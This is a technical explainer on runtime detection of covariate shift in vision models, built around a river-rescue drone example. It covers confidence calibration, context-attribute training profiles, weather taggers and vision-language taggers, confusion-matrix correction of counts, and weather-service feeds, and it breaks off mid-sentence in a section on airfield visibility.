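# Detecting covariate shift at runtime in computer-vision systems

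## What covariate shift is and why a vision model can miss it

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that a trained model receives, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In computer vision, the usual cause is a change in weather, light, place or the state of the camera. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes a small rescue drone that searches a river for people in danger while snow is falling. The drone's detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score, marks a possible victim with a confidence of 0.43, but its training data contain few snowy images. The drone can break off its search and follow the figure, or it can ask its operator first. A runtime check for covariate shift is meant to help with that choice by running alongside the model and testing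 whether the training data represented the present conditions well.

Write X for the image and Y for the correct answer, here "person" or "no person". DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for monitoring data, gives the formal definition as two conditions:

P_train(X) ≠ P_live(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_live(Y | X)

In covariate shift, the images change but the correct labels do not, so a swimmer in the snow should still be labelled a swimmer. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, as when many more of a rescue drone's images contain people after a flood. In concept drift, the images stay the same but their correct labels change, as they would if the rescue service began to count stranded animals as victims. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) attributes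 covariate shift to faulty hardware or software, an environment harsher than the designers expected, biased sampling of the training data, and use in a place the system was not designed for. Its simplest example is a model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

In the formula, "covariate" means the whole input X, but Abraham and colleagues use it for measurable attributes such as rain or terrain. Calling these "context attributes" makes the two meanings easier to tell apart.

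The condition that P(Y | X) stays fixed is an idealisation. DataEval gives heavy fog as an example of covariate shift, on the grounds that the mapping from image to label has not changed. That is reasonable as long as the object is still visible. In dense enough fog, a river looks the same with or without a swimmer in it, so the best answer depends on how often swimmers are present, which the image does not show. Suppose that half of the blurred dark shapes in the training flights were people, because volunteers had staged the scenes, but that only one in fifty is a person on real missions. For such a shape, P(Y | X) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02, even though the definition of "person" has not changed.

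Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran into the same difficulty when they brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As the brightness rose, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%, and they ask whether one washed-out picture still shows a dog. A shift in the images also tends to bring a shift in the labels, as when snow keeps people away from rivers. According to DataEval, real events often mix all three kinds of shift. Covariate shift is best treated as a working assumption that the conditions have changed but the task has not, and that the image still holds enough information to do it.

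### Why the model's confidence is a poor warning

When snow makes the detector unreliable, its confidence sometimes falls, but this is not a dependable alarm because the detector computes the confidence score from the same pixels, with the same learned weights, as the box being scored. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with softmax, the function that many classifiers use to turn raw outputs into scores that sum to one over a fixed list of classes. Softmax scores assume that the list is complete, which the open world does not guarantee, so they cannot be treated as the probability that the model is right.

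Developers can calibrate a detector by correcting its scores to match observed accuracy, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are right. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that calibration often fails when the data change, leaving the detector overconfident or underconfident by amounts that vary with class and object size. In snow, the drone's score of 0.43 might therefore correspond to a 10% chance of being right, or a 70% chance. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues built a large benchmark of how uncertainty estimates behave under shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Abraham and colleagues cite it for their claim that covariate shift can produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

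Even perfect calibration would not reveal missed objects, because a detector scores only the boxes it outputs. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. In snow, the three YOLO detectors lost 23 to 24% of their mAP50, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. Yet their expected calibration error stayed below 0.03 throughout and was slightly lower in snow than on clear days. To calculate this error, one groups the boxes by score, takes the difference between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of boxes.

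The figures for people show how both can be true. In snow, 77% of the boxes that the smallest YOLO model labelled "person" were correct, compared with 69% in clear weather. But the model found only 39% of the people in snow, compared with 45% in clear weather. A monitor that tracked only the scores would not have raised an alarm.

The clear images come from one dataset and the bad-weather images from another, so part of the drop may be due to different cameras and roads. Buses and trucks account for most of the drop in snow, where detection of cars did not get worse, and the snow set contains only 68 buses. Calibration also did not stay steady for every design. In snow, the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 to 0.24, and that of DETR, which uses a transformer, rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Still, the calculation of calibration error leaves out missed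 objects, whatever the dataset.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a project still in progress, that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". They set a detector's score threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% with the same threshold. A separate threshold for night restored the 20% limit but resulted in 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

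One advantage of monitoring confidence is that a change in lighting that doesn't affect the model's predictions won't affect its scores either. DataEval therefore recommends monitoring the model's uncertainty where irrelevant shifts would otherwise cause constant alarms. It warns on the same page that this method misses every case in which the model is certain and wrong. In the river example, the score of 0.43 also doesn't show its cause. The figure in the image may be far away or half under water, or snow may have affected the score. The detection threshold in Abraham and colleagues' worked example is 0.4, so a rule based on the score alone would let the drone act.

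### Comparing the context instead of the image

The alternative is to examine the conditions instead of the score. The context, C, is the weather, light, place, terrain and camera state in which an image is taken. Each measurable part, such as rainfall or the height of the sun, is a context attribute. A check can compare the present context with a training profile, which records how often each attribute and each combination of attributes occurs in the training data.

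Comparing images directly is difficult because a colour image of 768 by 768 pixels consists of about 1.8 million numbers, and no dataset comes near to filling a space of that size. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span, so strictly only the training images are certain to be in the distribution. A context described by ten attributes, by contrast, has few enough combinations to count. Abrecht and colleagues make the same distinction between a distribution that people describe in words, by weather and road features, and the distribution of the pixels.

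The relation between the two shows what a context check can pick up. The distribution of images is a mixture over contexts:

P(X) = Σ_c P(C = c) · P(X | C = c)

The input distribution P(X) can change because the context weights P(C = c) change, for example with more snow and less sun, or because images within one context come to look different, which changes P(X | C = c). A context check detects only a change in the weights. On a single flight, the drone is in one context at a time, so there are no weights to estimate, and the practical question is how much training data exists for that context.

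Checking outside information about the scene against the training data gives operators a warning they can understand. An operator can see what is wrong from a message such as "Snow, low sun, river bank: 12 of 40,000 training images" (the numbers are invented), but not from an abstract distance between image features. The warning can also come early, because a snow forecast is available before take-off, and even in flight the check can finish before the detector has processed an image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that an anomaly in a model's internal signals may come from unfamiliar data or from the model's misreading of familiar data, with no way to tell which. Context from an outside source avoids this ambiguity because it does not pass through the model.

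A check on context attributes misses any shift that no attribute describes. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the properties of the world that matter. Abraham and colleagues recall the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. The investigation cited the unlit road, which a context attribute could record, but also her dark clothing and the position of the reflectors on her bicycle, which hardly anyone would have listed beforehand. When Dario and colleagues blurred and brightened images in a runway-detection experiment, the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same, so a check on those records could not detect the change. Attributes are also coarse, so "snow" can mean anything from a few flakes to a whiteout.

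### Design domain, training distribution and model scope

Dario and colleagues separate three questions that people often confuse:

- Is the system inside its operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which it is designed to work?
- Is the input in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data? If not, it is out-of-distribution (OOD).
- Is the input within the model scope, the set of inputs on which this particular model is in fact correct?

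Guérin and colleagues introduced the idea of model scope, which they write as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the model and Ω is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. People decide on the ODD and write it down, and the training distribution follows from the data they collected, but the scope depends on the trained weights and changes if the team retrains the detector. Nobody can map the scope completely, because that would require the right answer for every possible image.

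If the rescue team has declared that its drone may fly by day, in moderate wind and in light snow, the sighting at 0.43 is inside the operational design domain (ODD) but out-of-distribution, because the training data contain so little snow. The image is within the model scope if the detector is right that the shape is a person, and out of scope if the shape is a log. At that moment, the operator doesn't know which it is, and the drone's output doesn't show it. The same detector might also mistake a log for a swimmer on a clear July afternoon, when the image is inside the ODD and in-distribution.

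This kind of context check mainly addresses the gap between the ODD and the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside, and the model may never have learned it because it appears in only a few training images. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because developers usually collect data to match it, though they present this as a choice. In LARD, the existing runway dataset they used, only about 64% of the training images met the ODD they had specified.

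Unfamiliar data does not always cause errors. Mahin and colleagues' YOLO models were trained without foggy images but performed almost as well in fog. An alarm from a context check therefore indicates that an input differs from the training data, and experiments are needed to measure how well it predicts mistakes. Researchers also have not settled on common terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as out of scope when the model's internal features lack the content its predictions rely on, whether or not the prediction is correct.

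### The 2021 proposal

Abraham and colleagues wanted a drone that lowers its own autonomy when its vision becomes unreliable. They proposed estimating reliability in two ways. The first is to compute the model's uncertainty from known sensor noise and from how much repeated predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The second is to analyze how covariates, such as weather and terrain, relate to the model's performance. If either estimate raises concern, the paper's rules require the drone to ask its operator before it acts.

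This workshop paper proposes a design but offers no evidence that it catches errors. The team had built a weather classifier and applied an existing image-segmentation model to river footage from a fire department, but they had not joined the parts into a working system or tested the thresholds. They state that the percentages in their diagram of training conditions are made up for illustration.

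It names four sources of information about a system's present context. Weather services supply observations and forecasts for the area. Onboard sensors measure conditions at the drone, such as light or vibration. Operators can report what they notice, such as ice forming along the bank. Automated taggers, which are classifiers that label an image with attributes such as "snow" or "night", can tag both the live video and the training images, so that the two can be compared using the same labels.

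## Tagging training images and live images by condition

To build a training profile, a team chooses context attributes, tags every training image with a value for each one, and counts the results. Choosing attributes that affect the detector is harder than counting. Taggers also make mistakes, often in bad weather, when the check matters most.

### Choosing the attributes

Most teams can start from the lists of conditions that standards bodies have written for operational design domains. ISO 34503, an international standard for automated driving, arranges conditions in a tree, from general headings such as weather down to specific items. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extends part of this tree to 232 concepts: 96 for scenery, 55 for road markings, 27 for traffic signs, 12 for weather and 42 for "trigger conditions", such as a sign that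 has become hard to read. ASAM OpenODD, an industry format, has three top-level headings: scenery, environment and dynamic objects (*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, 2025). A river-rescue team could drop the road markings but would have to add altitude, camera angle and the type of riverbank.

A tree lists attributes without showing how they depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore splits the ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the attributes, and an ontology, which records the relations between them. These relations matter when counting images for each combination of conditions, because some combinations cannot occur. For example, a lack of images showing heavy snowfall under a cloudless sky is not a gap in the training data.

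Continuous quantities such as rainfall also need cut points. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* warns against fuzzy boundaries, because a team can measure coverage only if it knows which side of a boundary each image falls on. Dario and colleagues note that the boundaries set for the whole system in the ODD may not match the boundaries in the data that matter to the model. For example, a wind limit protects the drone's motors, but wind hardly changes the picture. Noon and late afternoon both count as "day" but can look very different over water.

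Standards cover the conditions experts expect to matter. Failure analysis can find others by looking for what the model's errors have in common. Abraham and colleagues cite research by Wilson and others, who found that object detectors perform worse on pedestrians with darker skin, whatever the time of day. Researchers who examined the data used to train such models counted about 3.5 times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. This count is a small training profile with one attribute, skin tone, which a list of weather and road conditions would not include. Because skin tone is a property of the person in the image, a weather service or light sensor cannot supply it before the detector runs.

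Some attributes appear only after the list is finished. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many detection datasets don't contain them, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The list therefore has to stay open, and each addition means tagging the whole training set again, which is a strong reason to automate the tagging.

Few public datasets come with the necessary tags. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, counted more than 600 real-world driving datasets published since 2012. Their details are rarely available as structured, searchable metadata, so researchers cannot easily search for night-time city driving or rare weather. Companies that commission their own data can specify such conditions in advance. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety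 in Autonomous Driving*, describe requirements that cover weather, lighting and type of road, as well as the number of objects to label. For existing data, *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) suggests filling in missing attributes from outside services, but notes that the results may be less accurate than information from the dataset itself.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the rescue drone's detector was trained on 10,000 images, of which 70% show clear weather and 1% show snow, and that 5% of all images were taken at night. These numbers and the others in the table are invented. The last column assumes that weather and time of day are independent, so 5% of the images in each kind of weather are night images.

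| Weather | Share of images | Images | Expected at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 7,000 | 350 |
| Overcast | 15% | 1,500 | 75 |
| Rain | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fog | 4% | 400 | 20 |
| Snow | 1% | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 500 |

A detector may learn something from a hundred snow images, but probably not from five images of snow at night. Each added attribute divides the images into smaller groups. Five kinds of weather, four light levels, four types of terrain and three altitudes make 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations, or cells. A cell holds about 42 images on average, but the images are not spread evenly. Snow at night covers twelve cells, one for each pairing of terrain and altitude, so its five images leave at least seven cells empty.

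The independence assumption serves only to simplify the arithmetic, and a real profile should count the combinations directly. Multiplying the separate shares would give five images with snow at night, but the actual number would be zero if the crew filmed all its snow on one afternoon, and could be fifty if it filmed on winter evenings.

Coverage can also look broader than it is when measured by the number of images. At 30 frames per second, a hundred snow images could come from little more than three seconds of one flight, with the same river, camera and snowfall in every frame. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) presents 503,875 weather images, but they come from 227 videos, an average of about 2,200 per video. A profile should record the number of separate flights or videos in each cell as well as the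 number of images.

Adding attributes makes the profile more precise but leaves more of its cells without images. Ouattara and colleagues' images carry twelve weather-related attributes, among them visibility, sky, ground condition, glare and road spray. Multiplying the classes they list gives more than 15 million combinations, about 30 for every image in the set. Many are impossible, but ruling those out would still leave most cells empty. One compromise is to count images only by pairs of attributes. The drone's four attributes produce 95 pairs of values, such as snow with night or fog with low altitude, and most of these will contain some images. However, a table of pairs can't reveal a gap that appears only when three attributes are combined. For example, the data may include snow at night and snow over riverbanks, but no snowy riverbanks at night.

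The team can also use the profile before deployment to decide what to film next. Abbaspour and colleagues treat data collection as a sequence of decisions in which developers try to jointly cover as many of the required conditions as they can while driving as few kilometres as possible. For the drone, one flight over a snowy bank at dusk would add more to the profile than ten more on sunny afternoons.

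### The drone project's taggers

Abraham and colleagues tag the weather with an ensemble of binary support vector machines. A support vector machine is a classifier that takes a list of numbers describing an image and separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Each machine in the ensemble classifies an image as having or lacking one attribute, such as rain, snow or light. Because the machines work separately, an image can receive both snow and rain tags, or no weather tag.

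For terrain, they use DeepLab, a segmentation model that assigns a class to each pixel instead of to the whole image. On the fire department's river footage, it identified the pixels belonging to the river and to people. Turning this pixel map into a context attribute requires another rule. For example, a team might label an image "open river" if water fills more than 60% of it and "riverbank" if water fills between 20% and 60%. The rule depends on accurate segmentation, and snow covering a bank can cause errors in a segmentation model just as it can in a detector.

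Abraham and colleagues expect that attribute classifiers could also tag clothing, viewing angle and occlusion, while people might have to label age, gender and race by hand. They give no accuracy figures for their two taggers, so evidence on how well weather tagging works has to come from other sources.

### Dedicated weather classifiers

Taggers built only for weather score very well on images similar to their training data and less well on others. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 120,000 images to choose between sun, rain, snow and fog in *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification*. Its F1 score was 98.8% on 12,000 further images from the same collection, and 94%, 82%, 79% and 79% on four outside datasets. F1 combines precision and recall. For snow, precision is the share of snow tags that are correct, and recall is the share of snow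 images that are tagged as snow.

The network tagged a scene with white gravel as snow, and a map of the pixels that influenced the decision highlighted the gravel. It could also mistake a white wall for snow. A drone with this tagger might report snow over a pale shingle bank in July and raise a false alarm. The network can give each image only one tag, so it had to pick one when an image showed both rain and fog.

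Ouattara and colleagues built their weather tagger from only the first nine layers of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. During training, the upper layers of such networks become insensitive to brightness, contrast and colour, which helps them recognize a car in any weather, but a weather tagger needs that information. In the group's twelve-attribute study, removing the upper layers raised the average F1 score from 0.90 to 0.99. This suggests that a team should be wary of reading weather tags from the upper layers of its object detector, even though that would save computing time.

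The score of 0.99 is probably too optimistic for a new river. The team kept training and test images separate and spaced out the frames it took from each video, but every video contributed to both sets. A test image may therefore show the same street, in the same rain, as a training image. In tests of weather type on three outside datasets, the best attention-based version of the tagger scored 0.98, 0.90 and 0.81. Ouattara and colleagues found no established reference datasets for the other eleven attributes, so nobody knows how far those scores would fall.

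The same study shows that a small drone could carry a tagger. A compact version with about 2.4 million parameters tagged all twelve attributes at 25 frames per second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. This version scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.79 on the outside datasets, slightly below the larger version.

Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. Three annotators labelled each image and the majority decided, but Ouattara and colleagues still call intensity highly subjective because the border between average and high is fuzzy. They are now linking road cameras to nearby weather stations to get measurements such as rain in millimetres per hour. Datasets also classify weather differently. One of the outside datasets puts fog, fog with rain and fog with snow into a single class, while Ouattara and colleagues separate them, so a tag that is correct under their definitions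 can be scored as an error on that dataset.

Other taggers also confuse similar conditions. *FujiView* (2026) trained a classifier on 6,149 webcam images to judge how visible a view is. It was right on 96% of the obscured views but only 70 to 72% of those labelled clear or cloudy, where the annotators had to distinguish "a few clouds" from "mostly cloudy but still visible". Most of the images were in the obscured class, which also helps to explain the high score. *RoadFormer* (2025), a study of road-surface tagging, reports frequent confusion between dry and wet roads and between wet roads and standing water. Confusing neighbouring classes does less damage to a training profile than confusing distant ones, provided the detector works about equally well on both neighbours. For example, a team would lose little by merging "clear" with "a few clouds", but much more by merging "clear" with "fog".

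### Vision-language models as taggers

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. A team can add an attribute by editing the instruction, without new training, which suits a growing list of attributes. Developers already use such models to label driving data. *M4World* (2026), a project on generating driving video, used Qwen3-VL to describe the weather and time of day in each clip from the first frame alone. Some clips last about a minute, long enough for a car to enter a tunnel or a rain shower, so a training profile would need tags at shorter intervals.

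Yoo and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on Seeing Through Fog, a driving dataset from northern Europe that has a weather label for every frame. They drew 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day. They counted a "fog" tag as correct for both light and dense fog.

| Condition | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
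| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model recognized only 9 of the 100 nighttime frames with light fog, and two other models that Yoo and colleagues tried got 4% and 5% correct. A single accuracy figure for "weather" would have hidden this, since the average over all eight groups is about 63%.

The results for clear weather are harder to interpret. The model tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. The tag may have reflected snow on the ground, while the dataset's label referred to the weather. For a detector of people on a riverbank, a white background can matter as much as falling snow. The "snow" attribute should therefore be split into falling snow and snow on the ground, as in Ouattara and colleagues' scheme, which records precipitation and ground condition separately.

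Ünal and colleagues tested a much longer list, with 232 concepts. They collected ten images for each concept and asked four models, released in 2024 and 2025, to name what the images showed. Overall recall was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.45 for Molmo-72B. On the twelve weather concepts, Llama 4 Maverick led with 0.77, followed by GPT-4o with 0.72, Gemini with 0.69 and Molmo with 0.32. Weather accounts for only 120 images, so Llama's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about six images. Newer models may do better, but recall varied enough between models and between groups of attributes to justify testing any tagger on the attributes a team plans to use.

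The wording of the instructions affected recall more than the choice between the two best models. GPT-4o's recall was 0.40 when it received all the concepts in one flat list. Ünal and colleagues then split the task between five "experts", for scenery, signs, markings, weather and trigger conditions, each with its own list, and recall rose to 0.59. It reached 0.73 when they also gave each expert reasoning steps. The weather expert, for example, had to look for visible precipitation, identify its type, and then choose between light, moderate and heavy. That version used about 24,000 tokens of instructions per image and sent each image to the model five times, which is practical for a training set but less so for live video.

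Some instructions made the results worse. Asking the model to identify the type of street first, and then to choose only from concepts that fit it, lowered recall to 0.22, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer. Asking it to review its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. A context check that first decides between "summer" and "winter", and then offers snow only as a winter option, could miss snow for the same reason as the street-type instruction.

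These figures leave out false tags because each image is labelled only with its main concept. If a model adds "fog" to a picture of a road sign, the label can't be used to check whether that tag is wrong. In a separate test on Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset with denser labels, Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92%, and 82% of its detections were correct. These elements were mostly roads, buildings and signs, so the figures do not apply to weather. However, they show that a model can reach high recall by tagging too freely, which would cause false alarms in a live check.

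Ünal and colleagues conclude that a vision-language model with a recall of 0.73 would miss too many violations to serve alone as an onboard ODD sensor. They recommend such models for offline work that people can review. Building a training profile is that kind of work. However, using a large, slow model for the training images and a small, fast one on the drone causes another problem.

### Why both sides need the same tagger

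If the training images and live images are tagged by different taggers, a difference in their tags may reflect the taggers rather than the conditions. Suppose people labelled the training images by hand and used "snow" only for falling snow, while Qwen3-VL tags the live video. On a dry winter day with snow on the ground, Qwen3-VL might tag a quarter of the frames as "snow", as it did with the clear frames from northern Europe. Only 1% of the training images have that tag, so the check reports a large shift, even though the training set may include many such days labelled "clear".

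If one tagger labels both sets, many of its errors appear on both sides and partly cancel. Let p be the list of true shares, such as 70% clear and 1% snow, and q the list of shares that the tagger reports. The confusion matrix M connects them. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the tagger outputs tag i when the true condition is j. Then

q_train = M p_train and q_live = M p_live

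and subtracting one from the other gives

q_live − q_train = M (p_live − p_train)

If the true shares are the same in both sets, the right-hand side is zero, so the reported shares are also the same, however inaccurate the tagger is. Using two taggers introduces two matrices, so the reported shares can differ even when the true shares are the same.

The cancellation has limits, because a poor tagger also makes real differences look smaller. If every night flight in the training set was clear and every live flight takes place in light fog, the true share of light fog rises from 0 to 100%. With the night-time recall that Yoo and colleagues measured, the share of fog tags would rise by nine percentage points at most, so a check with a threshold of ten points would miss the change.

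The equation also assumes that the tagger makes errors at the same rate in both sets, but covariate shift can change that rate. Qwen3-VL recognized 75% of clear frames by day but 21% at night, so the matrix M changes if the live flights include more night frames. A team can estimate separate matrices for day and night. A new river or camera is harder to allow for, because error rates may change there, as Ouattara and colleagues' scores fell on outside datasets.

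Cancellation also does not help with a single image. Suppose the drone is flying at night in light fog and the tagger outputs "clear". The check looks up clear nights in the profile and finds 350 images. If some of them show light fog that the tagger also missed, the detector has been trained on at least some examples of the condition. If all 350 are truly clear, the profile indicates good coverage for a condition that the training data do not contain. The count is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the images to tell them apart.

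Using the same tagger on the training images and the live video still removes one large source of false differences between them, and it is practical. A team can use a large vision-language model to suggest labels, have people check them, and train a small tagger on the checked labels. The small tagger then labels both the training images and the live video.

### Correcting the counts

A team that knows how often its tagger makes each mistake can estimate the true share of images in each condition by solving q = M p for p, where q holds the reported shares and p the true ones. Each column of M gives the fractions of one condition's images that receive each tag. To find M, people label a sample of images by hand, and the team counts the tags the tagger gave to the images of each condition. Recall figures alone are not enough, because they don't show which wrong tags the tagger gave.

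Yoo and colleagues' results contain enough for a small example with two conditions, snow and clear, and two outputs, "snow" and "not snow". Qwen3-VL tagged 179 of 200 snow frames as snow, which is 89.5%, and 53 of 200 clear frames, which is 26.5%. Half of the frames in each group were taken at night. The matrix is then:

| | True snow | True clear |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "snow" | 0.895 | 0.265 |
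| Tagged "not snow" | 0.105 | 0.735 |

Imagine a winter training set of 10,000 images in which the same model tags 30% as snow. This share is invented. If p is the true share of snow, the tagged share is

0.30 = 0.895 p + 0.265 (1 − p)

which gives p = (0.30 − 0.265) / (0.895 − 0.265) = 0.056. The raw count suggests 3,000 images of snow, while the corrected estimate is about 560. For a larger set of conditions, a computer solves the same equations for all shares at once, under the constraint that no share is negative and that they add up to one.

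The correction is unreliable when a condition is rare. The false-snow rate of 26.5% comes from only 200 frames, so its standard error, the typical error due to sampling, is about three percentage points. The estimate falls to about 70 images if the true rate is one standard error higher, and rises to about 1,000 if it is one standard error lower. The profile is meant to reveal such rare conditions, and for these it is better to have a person review the images. At five seconds each, reviewing all 3,000 images with a snow tag takes a little over four hours. Since the tagger also misses about one snow image in ten, the reviewer should check a random sample of the remaining images too.

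Solving the equations can also reveal that the matrix does not fit the footage. If the team applied these winter error rates to summer footage in which the tagger labels 1% of images as snow, the formula would give a snow share of minus 40%. This impossible result shows that the tagger mislabels clear scenes as snow far less often in summer, when there is no white ground to trigger the error. Constraining shares to be nonnegative would hide the problem by returning zero, so it is worth solving the equations without that constraint first.

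Correcting the profile does not correct the live tags. Under the assumptions of the winter example, only about one in six images with a snow tag shows falling snow (0.895 × 0.056 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17). If falling snow is equally rare on live flights, a live snow tag is just as likely to be wrong. Checking consecutive video frames helps little, because the same white bank will produce the same wrong tag in each one.

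### Conditions without a name

A confusion matrix cannot correct for a condition that is missing from it. A tagger that must choose from a fixed list will assign one of those labels to every image, even one unlike any it was trained on. It would probably tag smoke from a fire beside the river as "fog". Because the drone's profile contains 400 fog images, the check would show the conditions as reasonably well covered, even though the detector had never been trained on smoke.

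Letting the tagger leave an image untagged or mark it "other" reduces this risk. In the drone project's ensemble, every support vector machine can reject an image, and an image left with no weather tag is suspect. A team can give a vision-language model an "other" option, or have it describe the scene freely before it chooses from the list. Neither method is certain to work, since a classifier trained to separate fog from clear air may well tag smoke as fog. A team can test for the problem by removing one known condition, such as fog, from the tagger's training data and checking which tags the fog images receive.

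*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* avoids neural out-of-distribution detectors because a learned detector needs its own training and safety argument, and in a strict design process would also need its own operational design domain. The same objection applies to a learned weather tagger. The tagger also uses the same camera as the object detector, so heavy snow or a wet lens can cause errors in both at once.

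## Weather services and other external feeds

Weather service reports do not depend on the drone's camera, but they usually describe another place and an earlier time, and often a different quantity from the one that affects the detector.

### What a system can query

The figures in this table are typical, and each national service sets its own.

| Product | What it measures | Update | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
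| Airport report (METAR) | Wind, visibility, precipitation type, cloud height, temperature, pressure | Every 30 or 60 minutes | One airfield |
| Weather radar | Echoes from rain, snow and hail, converted to rainfall | About every 5 minutes | Cells of about 1 km |
| Short-range forecast | Calculated wind, temperature, cloud and rain for the coming hours | Every 1 to 6 hours | Grid squares of 1 to 3 km |
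| Official warning | Forecasters' judgement that a hazard is possible or imminent | Whenever they see a need | Part of a county, or several |
| Road-weather station | Road temperature, water or ice on the surface, sometimes visibility | Every 5 to 15 minutes | One point on a road |

A METAR is a coded weather report that airports issue for pilots. If the weather changes sharply between two regular reports, the airport sends an extra one.

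Radar covers the gaps between stations, but it measures rain well above the ground. The beam leaves the antenna at a slight upward angle, and the Earth curves away beneath it. At distance r, the height of the beam above the antenna is roughly

h = r sin θ + r² / (2 · 4/3 · R)

where θ is the angle of the beam, R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, and the factor 4/3 allows for the bending of the beam in air. At 100 km and an angle of 0.5°, the centre of the beam is about 1.5 km up, so the radar can miss snow or drizzle that forms lower down. According to an article on the website techyes (2022), the driverless-taxi company Waymo uses its own cars to find drizzle that the local radar misses.

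A forecast for one point can differ greatly from the forecast for the region around it. On the evening of 15 July 2026, the US National Weather Service expected 0.1 to 0.25 inches of rain (about 3 to 6 mm) at San Antonio's airport. For the wider area, it considered 2 to 6 inches possible, with 10 to 15 inches in a few places (Texas Public Radio, *After tornado, water rescues, severe weather threat continues overnight across San Antonio*, 2026). The forecasts are compatible because the regional one allows for the wettest spots, but a drone team working west of the city would have been badly misled by the airport figure.

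Official alerts vary in precision. In the United States, a watch means conditions favour a hazard, and a warning means the hazard is under way or about to begin. On one evening, a flood watch covered at least nine counties until the following evening, while a tornado warning covered parts of three counties and ended early when the storm weakened. A flood watch therefore gives a context check very little information about any one street or bend in a river.

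### One query, step by step

Suppose that the rescue drone is flying over its river on a January afternoon. Its software sends the drone's position and the time to a weather server, which returns the latest report from the nearest airport, 18 km away. This report is invented, but the format is real:

METAR XXXX 141450Z 24008KT 1500 -SN BKN008 M01/M02 Q1004

XXXX stands for the airport's code. The rest means that at 14:50 UTC on the 14th, the wind was blowing from 240° at 8 knots, visibility was 1,500 m, light snow was falling, and broken cloud covered most of the sky at 800 feet. The temperature was −1 °C, the dew point −2 °C and the pressure 1004 hectopascals. The software then sorts these values into the training profile's classes.

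| Field | Context attribute | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| -SN | Precipitation: light snow | Snow already lying on the bank |
| 1500 | Visibility: 1 to 2 km | Mist over the water |
| BKN008 | Sky: mostly cloudy | Brightness of the scene |
| M01/M02 | Temperature: near freezing | Ice on the lens |
| 24008KT | Wind: light | Gusts in the river valley |

The report does not include the height of the sun, but the software can calculate it from the position and time:

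sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here h is the sun's elevation, φ is the latitude, and δ is the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date. H is the hour angle, which grows by 15° for every hour after solar noon. At 47° north on 14 January, δ is about −21.5°. Three hours and twenty minutes after solar noon, H is 50° and the sun is about 8° above the horizon, so the attribute is "low sun". This is the most dependable attribute because it needs no weather instrument, although cloud or a cliff may hide the sun.

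The training profile needs attributes from the same kind of source as the live check. Weather services archive METARs, so a team that logged the time and position of its training flights can look up a report for every image. It should choose the latest report available when the camera took the image, even if a later one is closer in time, because the live check can only use reports that have already been issued. Mixing weather reports with image tags causes the same problem as using two taggers.

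### What an airfield's visibility means for a camera

Visibility looks like the most useful field for a vision model, but it is easy to misread. An automatic station typically sends light through a small volume of air near the runway and measures how much the air scatters. It converts the result into the distance at which a dark object would keep about 5% of its contrast against the sky. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so the share that remains at distance d is

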